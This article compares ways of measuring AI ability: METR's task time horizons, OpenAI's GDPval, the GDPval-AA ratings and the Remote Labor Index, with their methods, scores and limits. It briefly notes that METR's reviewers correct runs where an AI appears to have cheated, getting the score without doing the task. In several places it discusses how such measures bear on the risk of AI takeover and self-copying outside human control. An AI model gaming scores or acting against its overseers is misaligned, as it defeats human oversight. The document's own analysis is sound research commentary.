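# Economic-value and remote-labor measures of AI ability, compared with task time horizons

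## What a time horizon measures and why people look for alternatives

A time horizon measures how much work an AI system can do on its own. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its graph of rising horizons has become one of the most widely cited charts of AI progress. Other measures compare an AI's output with work that professionals did for pay. The main ones are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects.

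Many people follow these measures to learn which jobs AI will change. Others worry about what an AI might do against the wishes of the people running it. They face the harder question of what evidence would show that an AI could carry out a long plan in a world that nobody had prepared for it. The extreme case is takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against people's will. Nobody can run a takeover as a test, so researchers give AI systems smaller tasks and draw conclusions from the results. How well those conclusions hold depends on how closely the smaller tasks resemble the larger one.

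Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon with this use in mind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They warned that sufficiently capable AIs could develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy themselves outside human control. They noted that many AI developers have committed to basing their safety precautions on measured capabilities, so a misleading measure could lead to the wrong precautions.

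### How METR arrives at the number

The method starts from a set of tasks, originally 170, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six took a person 30 seconds or less, 97 took between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems. For example, a person takes about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to write custom code for graphics chips that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.

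METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. In the original study, these people had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. One very slow person distorts this kind of average less than an ordinary one. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

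Next, the AI attempts the same tasks. The original study used eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six. METR tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. A program scores each run, and the run counts as a success if its score reaches a threshold set at human performance. Human reviewers then look at runs in which the AI seems to have cheated by getting the score without doing the task, and correct the result.

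Each AI now has a success rate for every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

p(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The fit yields h and β for each AI. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the logarithms are base 2, β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length.

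For an AI with h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, a 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so p = σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, so p = σ(−1.2), about 23%. The same curve reaches 80% at roughly 1 hour 37 minutes, and 99% only for tasks shorter than two and a half minutes. This steepness is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and here the ratio is about five.

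The 99% horizon would be more relevant for a plan that one serious mistake can ruin, but it is very hard to measure directly. METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

People often misread time horizons. An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every 8-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results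 on the rest. METR also wants each task to be a coherent unit of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

The human in the comparison is a newcomer to the work. On some repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 2-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who knew the project might need only a few minutes.

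### From two seconds to about a work week

In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Models from 2024 alone suggested a faster doubling time of about 143 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

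In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of the measure that uses a larger set of 228 tasks. The revision narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR (2026) also disclosed that only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the other times were estimates. This weakness grows as time horizons lengthen.

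AI systems reached the top of the new set within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had since joined METR, recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test is nearly exhausted. When an AI solves almost every task, there are few failures to show the task length at which success drops to half, and the fitted curve has to extend past most of the tasks.

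Choices in the analysis matter more at that stage. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

In November, METR published an update with a harder set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of these tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including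 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, but they agree with METR's earlier numbers, since 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September at that pace.

The growth rate of time horizons seems fairly reliable, but the individual values seem much less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true value could be anywhere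 from about 17 to 92 hours.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is not known whether difficulty keeps rising as METR assumed for tasks that take a week or a month, and 29% of the task lengths in the data were already expert estimates because METR had no valid human timings for them.

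METR has meanwhile begun to use other kinds of evidence. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it tested the model on five tasks over ten business days to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in November METR estimated AI was already speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Such an estimate describes AI's effect inside one company, which can't be inferred from a time horizon.

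### Why critics want something else

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share screenshots of the graph, often with the message that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained with complete instructions, and a program can usually check the answer. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing results that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks even within its own set.

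The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Most work that lasts for months requires collaboration, so it is rarely self-contained in the way a 10-minute job can easily be. METR calls it "fraught" to speculate about what a time horizon of months or years would mean.

The November update gives direct evidence of the difference. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success automatically. Computers can also check success automatically on METR's older tasks. If this explanation is right, the training and the test favor the same kind of work, and a time horizon will tend to overstate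 what an AI can do on other kinds.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At 80% success, Naam found, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure the longer horizons; Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Naam also acknowledges the objection that staff may give an AI jobs that nobody could have finished. Still, only a large error could explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra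 at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

GDPval gets closer to real work by having experts compare an AI's output with a professional's. Its tasks come from many occupations, and each asks for a deliverable, the finished file or files that a client or employer wanted. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the AI's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's, which is called the reference deliverable.

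The other way is to use work that a market has already priced. Somebody wanted this work enough to pay for it, which is not true of most test questions. An early example, which Kwa and colleagues mention, is SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork with total payouts of more than $1 million. The Remote Labor Index applies the idea to freelance projects well beyond software. Its main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as at least as good as the reference deliverable.

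### Open-world competence and opposition

Critics who call METR's tasks unrealistic may mean that the tasks require little open-world competence, which is the ability to reach a goal when instructions are incomplete, information is missing, conditions change and nobody has prepared the setting. Or they may mean that the tasks include no other agents who notice what the AI is doing and act to stop, exploit or outdo it. The difference matters a great deal for the risk of AI takeover.

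A system can have either ability without the other, so being good at one is weak evidence of being good at the other. A chess program can cope with strong opponents, but it plays on a board of 64 squares and knows all the rules. Someone settling a dead relative's affairs has to deal with incomplete papers and unfamiliar bank forms, and spends much of the time working out what needs to be done, but usually no one is trying to make them fail.

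METR's results are mainly evidence about open-world competence. In the original study, the AI systems struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out relevant information. The tasks involved almost no opposition. Five of them asked for code that would withstand an adversary, but the AI only had to write the code, rather than deal with people who had noticed a plan and wanted to stop it.

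A takeover would require both abilities over a long period, and the AI might not get a second attempt, so it matters which of them a test measures. An AI that completes a week of well-specified programming has shown that it can keep a long piece of work coherent, which any long plan would need. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may add evidence about less tidy work, or work that a client actually wanted. But a client who pays for an animation or a floor plan wants the work to succeed, whereas people in the way of a takeover would want the AI to fail.

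## GDPval: comparing AI work products with those of professionals

In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals compare an AI's work with that of a person in their own field, without knowing which is which. It relies on human judgment because no program can tell whether a nursing care plan or a legal brief is any good. The same is true of most office work, whereas most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to the US economy.

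### How a task gets into GDPval

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each supply more than 5% of US GDP, including government, manufacturing, health care and finance. Within each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent ones. Retail trade has only four occupations on the final list, so the total is 44 rather than 45. The list, which appears in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, concierges, pharmacists and supervisors of police detectives. Together, people in these occupations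 earn about $3 trillion a year.

OpenAI then recruited people from each occupation to write tasks based on their own work. Applicants needed at least four years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them. Those accepted had 14 years on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the deliverable the professional produced. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has released the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and its published scores come from this smaller set.

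One of the released tasks is for audio and video technicians. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis prints the full request in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The AI must act as a touring band's technician and draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram showing the crew at each venue where everything goes. The band has five members. The two lead singers use in-ear monitors, so each singer's microphone signal has to be split between those monitors and the venue's mixing desk. They also want ordinary floor monitors (wedges) in front of them. The drummer sings too, and wants a wedge at the 10 o'clock position that carries both singers' voices. The bass player wants a microphone for banter, and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own box to connect to the sound system.

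The deliverable is a PDF stage plot with icons for every amplifier, microphone, monitor and box, a label beside each performer's microphone and wedge, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs across the top. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, and the wedges must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, so it is on the left of the page, and confusing the two would reverse the band's layout. The request leaves few choices open, but it takes some knowledge of the trade, and a correct plot could still be too cluttered for a stagehand to use.

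Before a task entered the set, OpenAI's models screened it for possible problems, such as missing files or work that looked too trivial. A generalist then checked it against the project's rules, someone from the occupation confirmed that a colleague could do it with the material provided, and a third reviewer worked with the task's author on revisions. On average, five people reviewed each task.

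GDPval's human times are less reliable than METR's because they are the professionals' own estimates, checked by other reviewers, whereas METR timed people for most of its original tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean of 7 hours in their main text and 6.7 hours (404 minutes) in their cost analysis. Their table of the released tasks lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5, with a few very long tasks, the longest 100 hours, pulling the mean up. They do not explain why this mean is higher than the other two.

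### The comparison

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch results, each AI attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per AI. GDPval's main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. OpenAI also trained an automated judge to imitate the graders, but does not consider it a full substitute for them.

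An AI as good as a professional would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in favor of both. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, two equally skilled people would each win 45% and score 55%.

The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI removed the models' names from file names but did not change the writing style.

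### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate at launch, 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to Aigazine. GPT-4o, which was then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. o4-mini and o3, which OpenAI released between GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored about 29% and 35%. Claude did especially well on layout and other visual qualities, while GPT-5 was better at plain text and at following instructions.

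Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models had risen roughly linearly over time, which is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, β, to the number inside σ, and σ is almost straight between about 20% and 80%. So if an AI's horizon doubled at a steady pace, its success rate on a fixed set of tasks would rise almost linearly until it got near the top. It is uncertain whether win-or-tie rates behave like METR's success rates, but a linear rise on GDPval is not evidence that progress is slower than METR's graph suggests.

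After the launch, scores rose faster. Aigazine reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Argus Report gives 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 therefore scored about 44 percentage points higher than GPT-5 had the previous summer, compared with a 25-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. These later figures are second-hand, and it is unclear whether OpenAI graded every model the same way.

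The 83% seems to be the newest published win-or-tie rate. The launch page for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, has scores from dozens of tests but no GDPval score for that model or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The professional tests on the page leave more room for improvement. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which an AI carries out workflows across several simulated business applications. OpenAI may have dropped GDPval because scores were nearing the maximum, but it doesn't explain the omission on the page. Apparently, no one has published a comparison of the strongest models of late 2026 with GDPval's professionals.

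### Why the AI's work lost

OpenAI used a model to sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost mostly because they did not follow instructions. Their responses often omitted a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. In a revised version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report that a requested deliverable was missing in 7.8% of Gemini's samples and 6.0% of Grok's, but in less than 2% of Claude's and GPT-5's. Graders cited factual errors in only 2 to 3.5% of samples from any model.

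These categories leave most of the losses unexplained. For GPT-5, they add up to about 18% of all samples, but GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. In the remaining losses, the grader presumably preferred the professional's version overall without pointing to a definite fault.

A second experiment supports this. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad the losing GPT-5 deliverables were. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In another 23%, the second expert preferred the AI's version.

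If those shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, roughly 82% of its deliverables were at least usable, although only 39% matched or beat the professional's. About 2% would have been catastrophic. The win-or-tie rate is therefore a demanding standard for someone who only needs usable work. It is the wrong measure for someone who must avoid catastrophic errors, because it counts a slightly dull slide deck and a dangerous diagnosis equally as losses.

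Better prompting fixed some of the failures. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, which eliminated the squares. The prompt also cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64% and raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised the win rate by as much as 6 points. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved. A higher score can therefore come from better file checking or from training aimed at this kind of task, as well as from greater general ability.

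### What happens when the request says less

The stage-plot request specifies where the drummer's monitor goes and how to number the wedges. A real band manager might ask only for a stage plot and expect the technician to find out the rest. To test how much the details help, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average by removing information about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 then did the tasks, and experts graded its work as before.

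GPT-5 did worse with the shortened requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The experiment used an earlier version of the released tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results. The paper doesn't describe any professionals working from the shortened requests, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 relied on detailed instructions more than a person would. People would probably have done worse too, since some of the missing details were preferences that nobody could guess, such as the exact layout the client wanted.

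The full requests also appear to be realistic. Graders rated 89% of the released ones as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as requests in the real job, and only 3% as too detailed. But the requests they rated were for a defined piece of work. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write, and GDPval begins after that decision.

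Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and several others. The tasks are one-shot, so the AI cannot ask a question, show a draft or respond to criticism. All of the work is done on a computer. The set leaves out tasks that require much unwritten knowledge, access to personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. Thirty tasks can also cover only a small part of any occupation. The revised paper adds that OpenAI excluded dangerous or clearly harmful tasks, so GDPval does not directly test the skills that would be most worrying in an AI that acted against people's wishes.

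### How much time the AI saves

In its announcement, OpenAI said that AI models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running time and fees, not the human work of checking the output and putting it to use. The paper includes a calculation that counts some of that work.

Suppose a professional gives the task to an AI, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

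T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the AI's win rate and H is the time the professional would take alone. The first two terms apply every time, and the last applies only when the AI fails. If H is 7 hours, R is 2 hours, w is 0.5 and M is close to zero, then T = 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 hours. The AI did its part almost instantly, yet the professional saves only an hour and a half.

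The paper uses measured averages for the released tasks, H = 404 minutes and R = 109 minutes. It also considers a professional who keeps asking the AI for new attempts until one is good enough. Each attempt takes M + R, and success takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. The table shows how many times faster each approach is than a professional working alone, so a number below 1 means the approach is slower.

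| Model | Win rate | AI alone, no review | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's 90-fold advantage in raw speed thus shrinks to 12%, or 39% with repeated attempts. Its cost advantage is larger, at 18% and 63% respectively. GPT-4o was the fastest model but the only one that made the professional slower. Using the AI saves time only if M + R is less than wH, which with these averages requires a win rate above about 27%, and GPT-4o's was less than half that.

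Better models would save more time, but only up to a limit. With GPT-5.4's 83% and the other numbers unchanged, trying the AI once and redoing the work if it falls short would be about 2.2 times as fast as working alone. An AI that never lost would reach only about 3.6 times, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. To save more time than that, people would have to check the AI's work faster or be willing to stop checking it.

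The analysis understates the AI's usefulness in some ways. It assumes that the professional redoes the task from scratch whenever the AI's deliverable loses, although most of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable and a person could often repair them. It also leaves out the time people normally spend reviewing a human's work.

In other ways it is too generous. The column for repeated attempts uses one average win rate for all tasks. If every task had a 50% chance of success, a professional would need two attempts on average. If half the tasks had a 90% chance and half had 10%, the average win rate would be the same, but the professional would need between five and six attempts. This pattern is closer to METR's mostly all-or-nothing results for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they excluded the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh all the savings.

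### GDPval-AA

Human grading is slow: at an hour per comparison, the 1,980 comparisons behind one model's score would take a grader about a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues also foresaw that AI might surpass the human baseline, and suggested replacing it with the work of increasingly strong models. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 released tasks, deals with both problems by using AI judges to compare models with one another.

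Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a procedure in which every model works in the same scaffold, where it can run code, search the web and look at images, and has up to 250 turns to finish a task. OpenAI's launch tests were less uniform because OpenAI ran its own models with tools it had set up and ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' apps. Artificial Analysis then uses an automated judge to compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. The judge is not told which models produced the work. It comes from a panel of three, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the current version, no human expert grades the work, and the professional's deliverable is not part of the comparison.

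Artificial Analysis turns these results into Elo scores, a kind of rating best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that the judge prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between them matters. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and adding 500 points to every model would change none of the predictions. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix the scale somewhere, and it now does so by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

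In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points in either direction, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max had 1809. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

A rating of 1866 means judges would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 5.5 to the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. This percentage can't be read as a win-or-tie rate against professionals, because the opponent is another AI. The ratings could be the same whether every model beat the professionals or produced work that no employer would accept.

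Ratings from different versions are not comparable either. Claude Fable 5 led with 1932 points when Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) appeared in June. That is more than the newer Fable 5.2 has now, but the scale has since changed. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version anchored the scale to the work of human professionals, which gave readers at least a rough link to human work. Artificial Analysis (2026) adjusted the scale again in September, and version 2.1 then tied it to the DeepSeek model.

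Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Developers can train on GDPval's public tasks, and the company had already been shifting the index toward private tests to make it harder to game. Among the index's office-work tests, AA-Briefcase now has the most weight. It is built around business projects that last several weeks, with linked tasks and thousands of source files to search.

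## The Remote Labor Index: completing whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI system can complete a freelance project well enough that a client would accept the result. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. People grade the AI's work against a professional's version of the same project, a direct comparison with human work that GDPval-AA no longer makes. Most of the projects are private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them.

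Scale AI chose freelance work because it comes in complete, self-contained projects, which show clearly what AI systems can do on their own. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on RLI and GDPval rise. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate whole professions.

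### How the researchers chose the projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded 21 that did not suit a standardized test. Some, such as local photography, involve physical work. Others have results that take a long time to judge, as with search engine optimization, where the client has to wait to see whether a website rises in the rankings. They excluded back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website that users never see, because evaluators could not easily judge it on the grading website.

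The researchers then advertised a job in each of the other 43 categories and paid freelancers for samples of work they had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, paying an average of $41 each. To cover more unusual work, they also commissioned a few projects and approached people whose work they had found online.

Reviewers cut the 550 projects to 240 over several rounds, leaving projects in 23 of Upwork's categories. They left out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also removed projects with files that the grading website could not display, and projects that were incomplete or not good enough to serve as a standard.

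These filters probably lower scores by excluding back-end development, since AI systems are relatively good at programming, and raise them by excluding client contact and teamwork, which would require an AI to find out what people want. Mazeika and colleagues consider the resulting set of projects highly representative of remote work, but the automation rate is not an estimate of the share of Upwork jobs that AI could do.

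Each project includes the input files, the reference deliverable, and a written brief describing the work. The freelancer reported how long the work took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects, some over 100 hours or $10,000, raise the means to 28.9 hours and $632.60. Mazeika and colleagues found that RLI's completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

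The freelancer who had done each project supplied its brief and input files, and the researchers asked for clarifications or missing files when they needed them. Each project can therefore probably be done from the material provided. The projects may also be easier than they originally were, because a freelancer looking back can include details that the client explained only during the work.

On average, the freelancers had completed 89 jobs and worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, earning a total of $23,364, or roughly $10 an hour. The reference deliverables therefore show what a client can get from an experienced but inexpensive freelancer, which may not be the best work in the field. It is hard to say whether these freelancers or GDPval's professionals set the higher standard, because the two groups did such different work.

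### How people grade the work

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and both deliverables, and gives the AI's version one of three ratings:

- **1:** It satisfies the brief less well than the reference deliverable, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would not accept it.
- **2:** It satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
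- **3:** It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the reference deliverable.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that an AI could satisfy every item and still produce something unprofessional, especially in design. They instead had each evaluator make an overall judgment and explain it in writing.

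RLI's evaluators had at most 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, whereas GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison. RLI's evaluators also know which deliverable is the professional's, so a prejudice against AI work could lower the scores. But RLI's scale penalizes small differences less. A slightly duller slide deck would lose in GDPval, but in RLI it could still earn a 2 if it met the brief and a client would accept it.

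Even so, GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons but on only 1.7% of RLI projects. This gap of more than twentyfold more likely comes from the work itself than from grading differences, which seem far too small to explain it. GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI includes a lot of animation, 3D modeling, audio and architecture. A typical RLI project also takes a person about twice as long as a typical GDPval task.

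The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost every deliverable failed when the benchmark launched. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether evaluators would agree on work that is close to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. As a safeguard, they audited every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as successful.

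The Remote Labor Index also includes Elo scores, which are based on evaluators' direct comparisons of two AI systems' work. The evaluators pick the deliverable that is closer to being acceptable or, if both are acceptable, the better one. These scores can show progress among systems that fail nearly every project. The human professionals' score is fixed at 1,000, so the scores compare AI systems with human work, unlike the current GDPval-AA ratings. The systems tested at launch scored between 411 and 509.

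### A redesigned ring and a tree-care advertisement

In one project, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (long and pointed at both ends) instead of its emerald-cut one (rectangular with cropped corners). The freelancer gets an image containing a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model of the ring, along with photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

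The new stone has a different outline, so the metal prongs that hold it have to change too, but the rest of the ring should still look like the one the client owns. The pictures also have to match the model.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which compares the results of three models from 2026, Claude Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier AI systems had. Up close, however, the ring was still unprofessional because its prongs had a simple rounded shape that showed little effort. Someone glancing at the picture might have accepted it, but a client planning to have the ring made would have had reason to object.

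Another project leaves most of the visual decisions open. Skyline Tree Services wants an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds to explain how it cares for trees and to build trust in the brand. The only input file is a recording of the voiceover. The freelancer has to invent the characters and scenes, draw them in a consistent flat style, and time the movements to the voice. By contrast, GDPval's stage-plot request specifies even the direction in which to number the monitors.

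Newer models made smoother animations for this advertisement and matched them better to the voiceover, but Fable 5's work still fell short of professional quality. A third example required a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and Fable 5's version was not good enough either. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted any of the three as finished work.

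### Scores from October 2025 to July 2026

The table lists results from the launch paper and the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The project counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tested | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
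| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | 3 |
| Before July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
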